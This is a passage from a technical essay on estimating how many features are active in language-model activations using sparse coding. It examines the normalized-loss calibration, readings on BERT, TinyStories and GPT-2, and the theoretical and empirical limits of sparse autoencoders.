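The factor c² does not affect which code is best, so the procedure solves the original problem with λ/c in place of λ. Doubling the activations has the same effect as halving the sparsity penalty. The normalized loss, the average coefficient norm and the non-zero entries are the same as they would be on the original data with the smaller penalty. If λ is always set to a tenth of the largest coefficient, it also scales by c, and rescaling the activations changes none of these values.

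For k equal features at right angles and a fixed λ, the normalized loss is

k·( 1 + λ / (4(s − λ/2)) ).

With λ = 0.1, the normalized loss is 1.0025k for features of strength 10, 1.026k for strength 1 and 1.5k for strength 0.1. At a strength of 0.05 or less, no latent is active and the normalized loss is undefined. The readings from language models therefore warrant some caution, because the adaptive rule took too much compute for some of them.

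### The synthetic data and the "correct" reading of a/2

For the calibration, Deng and colleagues built activations with 256 dimensions from 1,024 features, whose directions they drew uniformly at random from the unit sphere. To get an average of *a* active features, they switched each one on independently with probability *a*/1024. They drew each active feature's strength uniformly from between 0 and 1. They then summed the active features, centred the data and added a little Gaussian noise. Each dataset had 16,384 activations, and the dictionaries had 2,048 directions, twice the number of features.

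The toy data resembled Conjecture's in the spread of feature strengths, but all features were equally common. Features that fire independently are the easiest case for a dictionary method, and later experiments on correlated features gave less favourable results.

An active feature has an average strength of ½, so *a* active features have an average total strength of *a*/2. Deng and colleagues therefore treated *a*/2 as the "correct" value of their measures, which is 20 for data with 40 active features. They explain this convention only in an appendix and compare the measured values with "the true sparsity *a*" in the main text, so a reader could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

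The convention is also slightly too low for small a, because the largest of a few random strengths falls short of 1. With about a active features, the largest strength averages roughly 1 − 1/a. The true coefficients would therefore give an average coefficient norm of 3.1 rather than 2.5 for a = 5, and 10.5 rather than 10 for a = 20.

On real activations, nobody knows how feature strengths are distributed, so nobody knows the factor for converting a reading into a number of active features. A reading of 10 could come from ten features of equal strength, about 20 with evenly spread strengths, or a larger number of mostly weak ones.

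### Results of the calibration

The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss followed the correct value closely up to readings of about 20, then levelled off. The number of non-zero entries was too high throughout. The final loss has no natural unit, so Deng and colleagues could not compare it with a count.

Noise is a likely reason for the excess non-zero entries. At a = 20 and the standard noise level, the noise added to one activation has a length of about 0.45. Among a thousand random directions in 256 dimensions, the one closest to the noise has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with it, and so a dot product of about 0.09. The greedy procedure activates any latent whose dot product exceeds λ/2, about 0.045 here, so noise alone can activate latents. Their coefficients are small, so they add little to a weighted count, but each adds 1 to the number of non-zero entries.

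### Three datasets without sparse features

A measure of sparsity should also show when data are not sparse. Deng and colleagues compared sparse datasets with a = 5, 10 and 20 with three controls, each scaled to the same variance in every direction:

- Gaussian data, with no preferred directions.
- Heavy-tailed data, which they made by drawing Gaussian vectors and rescaling them so that their lengths followed a Cauchy distribution. Most of these vectors are short and a few are enormous.
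- Rademacher data, in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random.

The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss were clearly lower for the sparse datasets than for the controls. The other two measures each failed on one control. The number of non-zero entries did not reliably separate the heavy-tailed data from the sparse data. This may be because the few enormous vectors raise the average largest coefficient, and therefore λ, so much that an ordinary vector activates only a few latents. The final loss did not reliably separate the Gaussian data from the sparse data, even after Deng and colleagues scaled all datasets to the same average length.

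The comparison improves on the 2022 work, which had no controls. But none of the three controls has structure that real activations might have without containing sparse features, such as much larger variance in some directions than in others. Deng and colleagues also did not try the mixture of a dozen clusters that a reader had suggested to Conjecture. A reading below a Gaussian's therefore rules out certain kinds of unstructured data, but it does not establish that the data are sums of sparse features.

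### Ablations and their limits

Deng and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Their measures followed the correct value up to the readings listed in the table.

| Setting changed | Standard value | New value | Readings accurate up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 20 |
| Dictionary size | 2,048 | 4,096 | about 16 |
| Noise level σ | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.2 | about 20 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 512 | no limit stated; results still good |
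| Dimensions | 256 | 64 | no limit stated; a = 20 hard to tell from the controls |
| Number of features | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 32 |

They concluded from the dictionary test that the method tolerates a dictionary at least four times too large, but they did not test one that was too small. A dictionary that is too small is the more worrying case for a language model, because nobody knows how many features the model has, and the derivation above suggests that each missing feature could raise the reading by much more than 1.

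With 64 dimensions, the measures still separated a = 5 and a = 10 reasonably well from the controls. Twenty active features are almost a third of 64, so the data are hardly sparse. The paper warns that having far more features than dimensions could also cause problems, because sums of so many features begin to look Gaussian.

In the last row, doubling the number of features raised the limit, which seems to contradict this warning, but it also made the dictionary exactly the right size. Across the tests in 256 dimensions, the limit was about 16 with four times as many latents as features, about 20 with twice as many and about 32 with equal numbers. Extra latents may give the procedure more ways to build a low-loss code from wrong directions. Three approximate limits are too few to establish the pattern, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the dictionary's size from that of the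 number of features. If the pattern is real, a researcher needs to know how many features there are to judge how far to trust the estimate of how many are active.

### How much noise the calibration covers

The noise levels sound abstract but are easy to convert. In the formula for the data, each of the d entries of an activation gets noise with variance aσ²/d, so the noise has an average squared length of aσ². The square of a strength drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 averages ⅓. Random directions in 256 dimensions overlap little, so the features together have a squared length of about a/3. The ratio of noise to signal is

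aσ² / (a/3) = 3σ²,

whatever the value of a. This is about 3% at σ = 0.1, 12% at σ = 0.2 and less than 1% at σ = 0.05. The calibration does not cover activations in which a larger share has no explanation in terms of features.

Even 12% is a demanding test for the normalized loss, because of the factor of ten. Suppose a = 20, so the correct value is 10, and M is about 0.9. A code that used only the true features would leave all the noise in the error. This would add 10·aσ²/M² to the loss, which is about 2.5 at σ = 0.1 and about 10 at σ = 0.2, enough to double the measured value. The best code can do better by fitting some of the noise with small coefficients, though these also add to the loss. Deng and colleagues judged from their plots that both measures followed the correct value well at each noise level, but they gave no error figures. The normalized loss may have followed it fairly loosely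 at σ = 0.2.

### Why a high reading cannot be inverted

A researcher converts a reading into a number of features by using the calibration curve to look up the number that would have produced it. This works where the curve rises steadily, but where it is almost flat, a small error in the reading becomes a large error in the estimate. For example, if the reading rose only from 22 to 24 as the true number of features rose from 40 to 80, an error of 1 in the reading would change the estimate by 20 features.

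The curve must level off eventually. A sum of independent features looks more like a Gaussian vector as the number of features grows. Because the normalized loss also ignores scale, its value for sparse data must approach its value for similar Gaussian data, which is fixed for a given dimension and dictionary size. A better optimiser might make the curve follow the correct value for longer, but could not make it rise indefinitely.

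A normalized loss on the flat part of the curve might come from 80 active features, from 200, or from Gaussian data with no sparse features. We can't determine from the loss alone whether the data are sums of features. If we already know that they are, the loss gives a rough lower limit on how many features are active.

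## Readings from BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2

After the calibration, Deng and colleagues applied the normalized loss to language models that were small by 2023 standards. They first measured the token embeddings of three model families, then every layer of four small versions of BERT, a model Google trained to fill in missing words. They took the results as evidence for both the linearity and sparsity hypotheses.

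### Token embeddings

A token embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before any other processing. It is the same wherever the token occurs, so its features can only be properties of the token itself. Deng and colleagues took embeddings from BERT Tiny, Mini, Small and Medium, from three TinyStories models (trained on simple children's stories), and from GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. They centred the vectors and learned dictionaries with eight times as many directions as an embedding has entries. The resulting codes explained over 90% of the variance in every model.

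They published the readings as plots, without a table of values, and described four results in the text:

- Every model's reading was much lower than that of a standard Gaussian.
- All the readings fell within the range where the calibration had worked, which ended at about 20 in the standard setting.
- Readings rose with embedding size, but more slowly than the size itself.
- BERT's readings were slightly lower than those of TinyStories.

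Deng and colleagues also looked at what some of the features meant. In GPT-2, the three strongest features of "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time. The nearest neighbours of the whole embedding mixed these meanings and included "episode", "playoff" and "summer". This is encouraging, but they examined only two tokens, which they chose for their clear meanings, and only the top three features of each, so the examples can't show whether the total count is right.

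Deng and colleagues thought the growth with embedding size matched the intuition that a model can separate more meanings in a larger space. But Gaussian data without any features should show similar growth, as a short derivation (not from the paper) suggests. Let x be a Gaussian vector with d entries of variance 1, so that its squared length is about d, and let D be its largest dot product with any direction in the dictionary. If a code with coefficients aᵢ rebuilds x exactly, then

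d ≈ x·x = Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·x) ≤ D·Σ aᵢ.

The coefficients therefore sum to at least d/D. The largest coefficient is usually close to D, so the weighted count is at least about d/D². With 8d random directions, D averages about 3.2 for d = 128, 3.4 for d = 256 and 3.6 for d = 512, so the lower bound is roughly 12, 22 and 39. This bound, like the readings from the models, rises more slowly than the dimension. Dividing each model's reading by that of a Gaussian of the same dimension would be more informative.

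### What a reading below a Gaussian's rules out

For embeddings, the Gaussian reference approximates the reading before training, because language models usually start with embeddings drawn at random from a normal distribution. The much lower readings after training are good evidence that training gave the embeddings some structure.

That structure need not consist of sparse features. Suppose a Gaussian in 256 dimensions has nearly all its variance in 30 of them. It has no sparse features, but a dictionary whose directions all lie in those 30 dimensions can reach a much lower reading than it would on a standard Gaussian. Ruling out this explanation would require a reference with the same variances and correlations as the embeddings.

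A later comparison suggests that real word vectors are less clearly sparse than toy data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GloVe word vectors, an older kind of embedding learned from which words occur together, and compared the results with those for Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. At a given sparsity, the gap in explained variance between the word vectors and the Gaussian data was smaller than the corresponding gap for toy data with about five active features. They used only one random seed for the word vectors.

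The number of vectors also affects the reading. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, and the dictionary for BERT Small and Medium has 4,096 directions, or about one for every seven tokens. A dictionary this large can partly adapt to individual tokens, which lowers the reading without revealing any features they share. A fair Gaussian reference would use the same number of vectors and keep them fixed. If Deng and colleagues instead drew new Gaussian vectors in every round, as their algorithm allows, the dictionary could not adapt to individual Gaussian vectors, and the comparison favoured the embeddings.

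### From a reading to a number of features

Deng and colleagues argued that, assuming linearity and sparsity, the embedding readings were a good approximation to the true sparsity because they fell in the range where the calibration had worked. But those two assumptions are not enough, because the calibration data also had features that fired independently, strengths that were evenly spread, and little noise. Embeddings could satisfy both assumptions without having any of these properties.

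The reliable range is also narrower for small embeddings. The smallest TinyStories model has 64-dimensional embeddings, and in the calibration at that size, data with 20 active features, for which the correct reading is 10, were already hard to tell from the controls.

Even a perfectly accurate reading is only a weighted count that depends on how the feature strengths are distributed. Reconstruction error adds uncertainty because the normalized loss multiplies the squared error by ten. For example, if every input has ten perpendicular features of strength 1, its squared length is 10. If noise keeps the code from explaining 10% of that, the squared error is 1, which adds 10 to the reading. The reading is then about 20, although only ten features are active.

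More generally, if a share *u* of the variance remains unexplained, *k* equal features give a reading of about *k*(1 + 10*u*). For *a* features with evenly spread strengths, the reading is about *a*/2 + 10*u*·*a*/3. The table uses these formulas to convert a reading of 10 back into a number of features.

| Unexplained variance | Active features, equal strengths | Active features, evenly spread strengths |
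|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | about 8 | about 18 |
| 10% | 5 | 12 |

So the same reading could come from 5 to 20 active features, even if we consider only two distributions of strengths and assume that noise is the only source of error. If the unexplained part instead contains features that the dictionary missed, the true number is higher than the values in the table.

"Over 90%" is a minimum, and the codes may have explained much more. The paper's two main measures could show whether they did. The average coefficient norm has no error term, so subtracting it from the normalized loss gives the error's exact contribution. Deng and colleagues describe the two measures' results on embeddings as very similar, which suggests the contribution is modest, but they do not report the differences.

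### The layers of BERT

For the second experiment, Deng and colleagues ran the four BERT models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and measured the activations at every layer. They doubled the dictionary size to 16 times the number of entries in an activation. They found that all layers were sparse by the normalized loss. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, the next layers were less sparse, and sparsity rose again towards the final layers.

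They suggested that the model detects more and more high-level features as it processes the text, then keeps only those it needs to predict the next token. BERT predicts missing words instead, but the same explanation could apply. The evidence for a rise and fall comes mainly from the deeper models, since BERT Tiny has only two layers after the embedding.

Comparing layers is difficult because Deng and colleagues lacked the resources to use the adaptive rule for λ here. They trained every dictionary with λ = 0.1 and then computed the final codes with a much smaller value for each model: 0.0027 for Tiny, 0.0037 for Mini, 0.0047 for Small and 0.01 for Medium. They chose these values so that the codes explained at least 98% of the variance in every layer.

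With a fixed λ, the reading depends on the size of the activations, because its error term is the reconstruction loss divided by the product of λ and the average largest coefficient. Suppose two layers each have ten equal, perpendicular features active, both codes leave 2% of the variance unexplained, and λ = 0.1. If the features in the first layer have strength 1, the error term is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and the reading is 12. If those in the second layer have strength 2, the error term is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the reading is 14. In practice the second layer's code would probably fit a little more of the noise, but the extra coefficients needed to do so would also raise the reading.

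The blog post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports that the activations passed between layers differ in size from layer to layer in many language models, and that SAE coefficients also differed in scale when its author trained on several layers at once. BERT rescales its activations at the end of each layer, which should limit these differences, but it learns a separate scale for each layer. If the middle layers had larger coefficients, they could look less sparse without having more active features. Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern with the average coefficient norm, but that measure also depends on scale when λ is fixed.

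Each model has one λ, which is determined by the layer that is hardest to reconstruct, so the 98% target gives the other layers a more accurate code than they need. A strict target can also force the code to fit noise. If noise is 3% as large as the signal, as in the standard calibration, a code that explains 98% of the variance must fit almost a third of the noise. With 12% noise, the highest level in the calibration, it must fit about four-fifths. The latents that fit noise are counted as active features.

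The low reading of the embedding layer may have a simpler cause than a small number of features. A few thousand common tokens make up most running text, so BERT Small's dictionary, which has 8,192 directions, could give each of them its own direction. The L1 penalty favours this, because a single direction aligned with a vector needs a coefficient equal to the vector's length, and the coefficients of any other exact code add up to at least that much. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the same token doesn't always produce the same activation, but the code could still be very short. In later layers, context changes a token's activation from one sentence to the next, so one direction per token no longer suffices. The loss of this shortcut might partly explain the drop in sparsity after the embedding layer, but Deng and colleagues did not test for it.

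### Untrained networks as a control

Repeating the measurement on a BERT with random weights could show how much of the layer pattern comes from training. For the embeddings, the Gaussian reference is a rough substitute for this test, but not for later layers, because even an untrained network receives real text, in which the same tokens recur.

Heap and colleagues ran this control, though with SAEs and not with the normalized loss. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings. For another, they used Pythia's weights from before training. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh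 Gaussian noise, so a token had no consistent vector.

Every SAE in the main comparison used k = 32, so differences in explained variance show how well 32 latents could reconstruct the activations. In many settings, the randomised models came close to the trained ones. The trained model often did far worse when its input was noise. An untrained network might therefore also give a reading below a Gaussian's, so such a reading in BERT's later layers is weak evidence that the model learned sparse features.

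Heap and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse and random weights preserve that sparsity. If an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z and the number of active features stay the same. If this explanation is right, an untrained network's activations really are sparse, and a good measure should detect that.

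The second explanation, that random networks make data look sparser than they were, would be worse for the measure. Heap and colleagues passed toy data with about five active features, and Gaussian data, through a small random network with two layers. At the same explained variance, the SAEs' code for the inputs was much sparser for the toy data than for the Gaussian data, but this difference was much smaller for the outputs. Random processing may therefore make featureless data look somewhat sparse. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more in transformers.

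Latents in randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few, whereas those in trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may capture more from a trained model than from a random one, even when the summary scores are similar.

So training BERT doesn't necessarily lower the reading. An untrained model whose activations mostly reflect the current token could have a very low reading, and training could raise it by adding features of the context. Higher readings in the trained model than in the untrained one, mainly in the middle layers, would support Deng and colleagues' explanation of the pattern. If both models' readings rose and fell across the layers in the same way, the text and the architecture would be the more likely cause.

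### The measure after 2023

No one appears to have published a repeat of these measurements on a later model, so the readings describe a few small models from 2019 to 2023. More recent evaluations of SAEs usually report sparsity and accuracy separately. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures sparsity by L0 and accuracy by the squared error or the "loss recovered". A loss recovered of 1 means that the language model predicts text as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals, and 0 means that it predicts no better than with the activations set to zero. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

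*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "normalized loss" differently, to mean the share of variance left unexplained. This is the reconstruction loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0.1 then means that the SAE explains 90% of the variance, regardless of how many latents are active.

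## The conditions under which a reading can be a count

Deng and colleagues named two assumptions behind their estimates, linearity and sparsity. Inferring the number of active features from reconstruction loss requires at least five assumptions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

| Assumption | Effect on the count if it is false |
|---|---|
| Each feature is a single direction | One feature can activate several latents |
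| Few features are active on each input | Several codes may fit equally well, and the loss stops rising with the number of features |
| The part of an activation that features do not explain is small and unstructured | The error raises the reading as if it were extra features, or hides features that the dictionary missed |
| The dictionary has a correct direction for every feature | The code replaces the missing directions with combinations of others |
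| Researchers know the distribution of feature strengths | The same reading fits very different numbers of features |

The last assumption matters more than the examples of equal and evenly spread strengths suggest. Suppose strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak features and a few strong ones. If *a* features with an average strength of *m* are active, their strengths add up to *am* on average, and the largest averages *m*(1 + ½ + … + 1/*a*). Dividing the total by the largest gives a weighted count of about 5.6 for 20 features. A reading of 10 would mean about 44 active features, compared with 10 for equal strengths and about 20 for evenly spread ones, even before accounting for shrinkage or error. An SAE's coefficients give some idea of the true distribution, but only if its latents match the features.

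### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose for now that a researcher knows the true dictionary and there is no noise. The "Canada" activation had exact codes with three, four and five active features. The researcher can safely take the sparsest code as the true one only if no other exact code is as sparse.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave a condition that is easy to check. It uses the coherence μ of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. If a code uses fewer than

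(1 + 1/μ) / 2

directions, every other exact code uses more.

The proof starts with two different codes for the same activation. Their difference combines some of the dictionary's directions into the zero vector. The smallest number of directions that can do this is called the spark, so the two codes together must have at least that many non-zero entries. If one has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more than half. Finding the spark requires a search through sets of directions, but it is always at least 1 + 1/μ.

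In the "Canada" dictionary, f₅ is half the sum of the other four directions. All five are therefore linearly dependent, but no four of them are, so the spark is 5 and codes with up to two active features are unique. The coherence is 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active feature. The true code has three active features, more than either limit allows, but it is the only exact code with three or fewer, so neither condition is necessary for uniqueness, though both are sufficient.

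A dictionary the size of the true one in the 2023 calibration has 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. If the directions are random, most pairs are nearly perpendicular, but the closest of the more than half a million pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The condition then gives (1 + 1/0.3)/2 ≈ 2.2, so the guarantee covers at most two active features. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a lower bound on coherence, which is 0.054 for a dictionary of this size. Even a dictionary that reached this bound would have a guarantee for at most nine active features, so choosing the directions more carefully would not help much.

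The spark of a random dictionary is much more favourable. With probability 1 it is 257, one more than the number of dimensions, so any code with up to 128 active features is the unique sparsest one. The remaining difficulty is finding that code without searching through every combination. Bruckstein and colleagues show that L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit both find it whenever the coherence condition holds. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method that, unlike the procedure of Deng and colleagues, re-fits all its coefficients after each step.

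Both methods also work well beyond the condition, because its proof assumes the worst case, in which every overlap between directions is as large as the largest one and they all add up. With 20 active features of strength 1, the interference on an inactive direction could then reach 20 × 0.3 = 6. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are much smaller and they have both signs, so they largely cancel. The typical interference is about √20 × 0.06, or 0.28, compared with a true feature's strength of 1.

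Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one active direction. They generated 100 random codes for each number of active directions, and both methods recovered the true codes with up to 26 active. That number does not apply to a language model, because the experiment had a known dictionary, no noise and only two directions per dimension. Related features in a trained network may also have similar directions. Still, a violated coherence condition is only weak evidence that sparse coding will fail.

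### Counting with noise

With noise, an exact code for the activation is no longer the goal, and even the true code leaves an error. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes is in general unstable under noise. They prove that it becomes stable if the true code is sparse enough and the dictionary suitable. In the version that Bruckstein and colleagues give, the true code has *k* active features and the noise has a length of at most δ. The sparsest code that fits the activation to within δ then has coefficients whose squared distance from the true ones is at most

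4δ² / (1 − μ(2k − 1)).

For a coherence of 0.3, the bound is 5.7δ² with one active feature and 40δ² with two. With three, the denominator is negative, so the theorem gives no bound.

Two codes can also have similar coefficients but different numbers of non-zero entries. Orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to select exactly the right features only if every active feature is strong enough compared with the noise. With one active feature and a coherence of 0.3, the theorem requires the noise vector to be shorter than 0.35 times the feature's strength. If strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in the calibration data, some features will always be too weak. Weak features hardly affect a weighted count, so it is a more realistic target than the number of active features when activations are noisy.

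### When the data determine the dictionary

In practice the researcher has to learn the dictionary from the same activations. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) and Wu and Yu (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, no small change to the true dictionary improves the objective, a property called local identifiability. A very different dictionary could still have a lower loss.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, went further and allowed for an unknown number of features. Their first theorem makes these assumptions about the data:

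- Every activation is an exact sum of features with non-negative coefficients, without noise.
- The number of features active on one input stays below a constant, however many features there are in total.
- When a feature is active, its average strength is not too small.
- The directions of any two features are nearly perpendicular.
- No feature often occurs together with any particular other one. Of the inputs that contain the first, the share that also contain the second is far below 1/√n, where n is the total number of features.

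If two dictionaries satisfy these conditions and fit the same data exactly, either they are nearly the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions, or one splits features of the other into finer ones. The smallest such dictionary contains the true features. The theorem covers only dictionaries that satisfy the conditions, so one that violates them could still fit the data well.

A second theorem shows that training can find the features. To prove it, Chen and colleagues also assume that the feature directions are random and that all features occur about equally often, and they simplify the SAE. In the simplified SAE, each latent has a fixed bias, which determines how often it fires, and an output so small that the latents do not affect one another during training. If the dictionary is large enough, training gives every feature at least one latent that closely matches its direction.

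The theorem's weak point is the condition "large enough", which requires roughly (1/p)^s latents per feature if each input has *s* equally strong features and each latent fires on a share *p* of inputs. With latents that fire on 1% of inputs, three active features require a million latents per feature, and 20 require 10⁴⁰. In the simulations of Chen and colleagues, a few latents per feature were enough. They attribute the difference to the interaction between latents, which the proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, the remaining error no longer contains it, so training does not push other latents to learn it again.

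The limit on co-occurrence seems to be real. Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions with three active per input, which puts the limit, 1/√n, at about 6%. The share of features that the SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached this value. With 100,000 features the limit would be 0.3%. Features in language constantly exceed this limit. In the "Canada" example, nearly every token that activates "North America" could also activate "country".

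*A is for Absorption* reports that, with such hierarchies, an SAE latent that seems to represent a general feature can fail to fire on some inputs where it should, because a latent for a more specific feature has absorbed it. The paper attributes this to training for sparsity and finds it in hundreds of SAEs for language models. A count of active latents therefore misses every absorbed feature.

A stable loss also does not show that training has found the right dictionary. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares SAEs with different random starting points on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between the dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with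 limited training, the loss can look settled while the dictionaries are barely more alike than random ones. Dictionaries can also disagree for other reasons, as the work on reproducible subspaces showed, but a researcher who stops training when the loss stops falling may be counting features with directions that are still changing.

### The floor under the reconstruction loss

If activations were sparse sums of features and nothing else, a large enough dictionary with enough active latents should reconstruct them almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues tested how the loss falls with size by training TopK SAEs on GPT-4 until they converged. With n latents in total and k active, the following formula described the results:

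L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k).

The loss is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n, so adding latents does not reduce the loss below that second term. The table gives some values from the formula.

| Active latents | Unexplained with 131,072 latents | Unexplained with 16.8 million latents | Floor |
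|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

The floor is an extrapolation, although including it made the fit substantially better. It cannot hold for an infinitely large dictionary, which would leave no error. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Adding latents reduces such noise so slowly that the loss would seem to approach a constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

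A floor of this size would be a serious problem for the normalized loss. If a fifth of the variance is noise, the noise variance is 25% of the signal variance, twice the highest level in the calibration. Assuming equally strong features and the usual λ, a code that left this fifth unexplained would give a reading of about three times the number of active features. A stricter target, like the 98% for BERT, would only make the code fit the noise instead of leaving it in the error.

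### What the leftover error contains

A floor could come from noise, from features that even large dictionaries miss, or from something that is not a sum of features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the error of several hundred published SAEs on them. They then fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation, using 150,000 activations to fit the map and the rest to test it.

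The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues call the explained part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues concluded that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

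They then compared SAEs of different sizes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. For a dictionary with W latents, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

0.186 + 2.708·W^(−0.317).

The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 at every SAE size. Only the linear error shrank as the SAEs learned more features, so the paper attributes the shrinking part to features missing from the dictionary. The table gives values from the paper's fits at three sizes.

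| Latents | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |

Both curves depend on the trend continuing beyond the largest SAE. The nonlinear error was roughly constant only in the middle layers of the two Gemma models. In other layers it fell somewhat as SAE size increased, though those layers had fewer SAEs to compare.

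Absent features tend to make a count too low, and fitted noise makes it too high. If the nonlinear error comes from interactions between features that the code already includes, it adds no features but still raises the normalized loss. Whether to correct a reading up or down therefore depends on what the error is made of.

Engels and colleagues ran three further tests to see whether nonlinear error really differs from unlearned features:

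- They predicted the squared length of each part from the activation. For a sum of nearly perpendicular features this should be possible with a linear formula. It worked notably less well for nonlinear error than for linear error.
- They trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.
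- They kept the dictionaries but replaced the SAE encoder with gradient pursuit, a more powerful search for coefficients. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

The last result makes it unlikely that a weak encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. Despite the second result, the nonlinear part may well contain some features too, because an SAE could still explain 41% of its variance, only five percentage points less than for the linear part.

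A small SAE and a large one also had large errors on mostly the same tokens. An average loss therefore combines tokens that the dictionary describes well with tokens that it describes badly, and a count is least reliable for the badly described ones.

### How the errors affect the model

Another way to test whether the error is just noise is to remove it and measure the effect on the language model's predictions. If the error were noise with no preferred direction, replacing an activation with its reconstruction should harm the predictions about as much as a random change of the same size. Engels and colleagues discuss work from 2024 in which the reconstruction did more harm, which would suggest that SAEs systematically lose something the model uses.

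Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, disputed that reading with a different baseline, in which they moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. The extra harm from the SAE then disappeared. This is plausibly because most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little to do with how activations normally vary, so moving along them hardly affects the model. SAE errors may be no worse than ordinary variation of the same size.

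Both results suggest that the error is unlike the calibration noise, which was equally strong in every direction. But they do not show that the error consists of missing features, since noise that varied in the same directions as the activations could produce the same results. Engels and colleagues also added the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time, and each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Relative to its size, the nonlinear part therefore affects the predictions about as much as the linear part does, so a researcher cannot subtract it as irrelevant.

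### Features with more than one dimension

Engels et al. found that Llama also has circular features like the one for the days of the week. How much a circular feature distorts the count depends on which directions the dictionary uses to represent it.

A dictionary can cover the plane of a circle of radius 1 with four directions at right angles. It needs four rather than two because coefficients cannot be negative. A point at angle θ then has coefficients |cos θ| and |sin θ|, so two latents are active. Over the circle, the sum of the coefficients averages 1.27 and the larger one averages 0.90. Dividing the first average by the second gives a weighted count of 1.41. If the dictionary instead has a separate direction for each weekday, only one latent is active at a time. An L1 penalty favours this solution because its coefficients add up to 1 rather than 1.27.

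A circle therefore counts as one or two active features, a small error compared with the others in this section. The error in the total number of features is larger, because the weekday circle can take up seven latents. Features with more dimensions could cause larger errors in both counts, since a feature that fills *m* dimensions may need up to *m* latents at once.

Other features may not fit into a dictionary. In synthetic recurrent neural networks, Csordás and co-authors found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains, and it is unclear what a count of active directions would mean for these. Smith has argued that the evidence supports only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and Mendel has argued that the hypothesis ignores multi-dimensional structure among SAE latents.

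More encouragingly, when Engels and colleagues applied their length test to the original activations, a linear formula predicted the squared length almost perfectly, as it should for a sum of many one-dimensional features. A circle centred on zero would make the prediction less accurate, because its points have the same length in every direction and a linear formula cannot represent that. Such circles can therefore account for only a little of the variation in length, unless some other direction also indicates when they are active. But the strongest features affect the test most, so many weak circles could still go undetected.

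## How correlated features let a wrong dictionary reach a lower loss

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction loss can be wrong even if every feature is a single direction and activations contain no noise. This can happen when features tend to occur together, as "country" and "North America" do, and the SAE is limited to fewer latents than there are active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this on synthetic data in *Sparse but Wrong* (first posted in August 2025, published at ICML 2026). The 2023 calibration could not have revealed the problem, because its features fired independently.

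### Five features, two of them active

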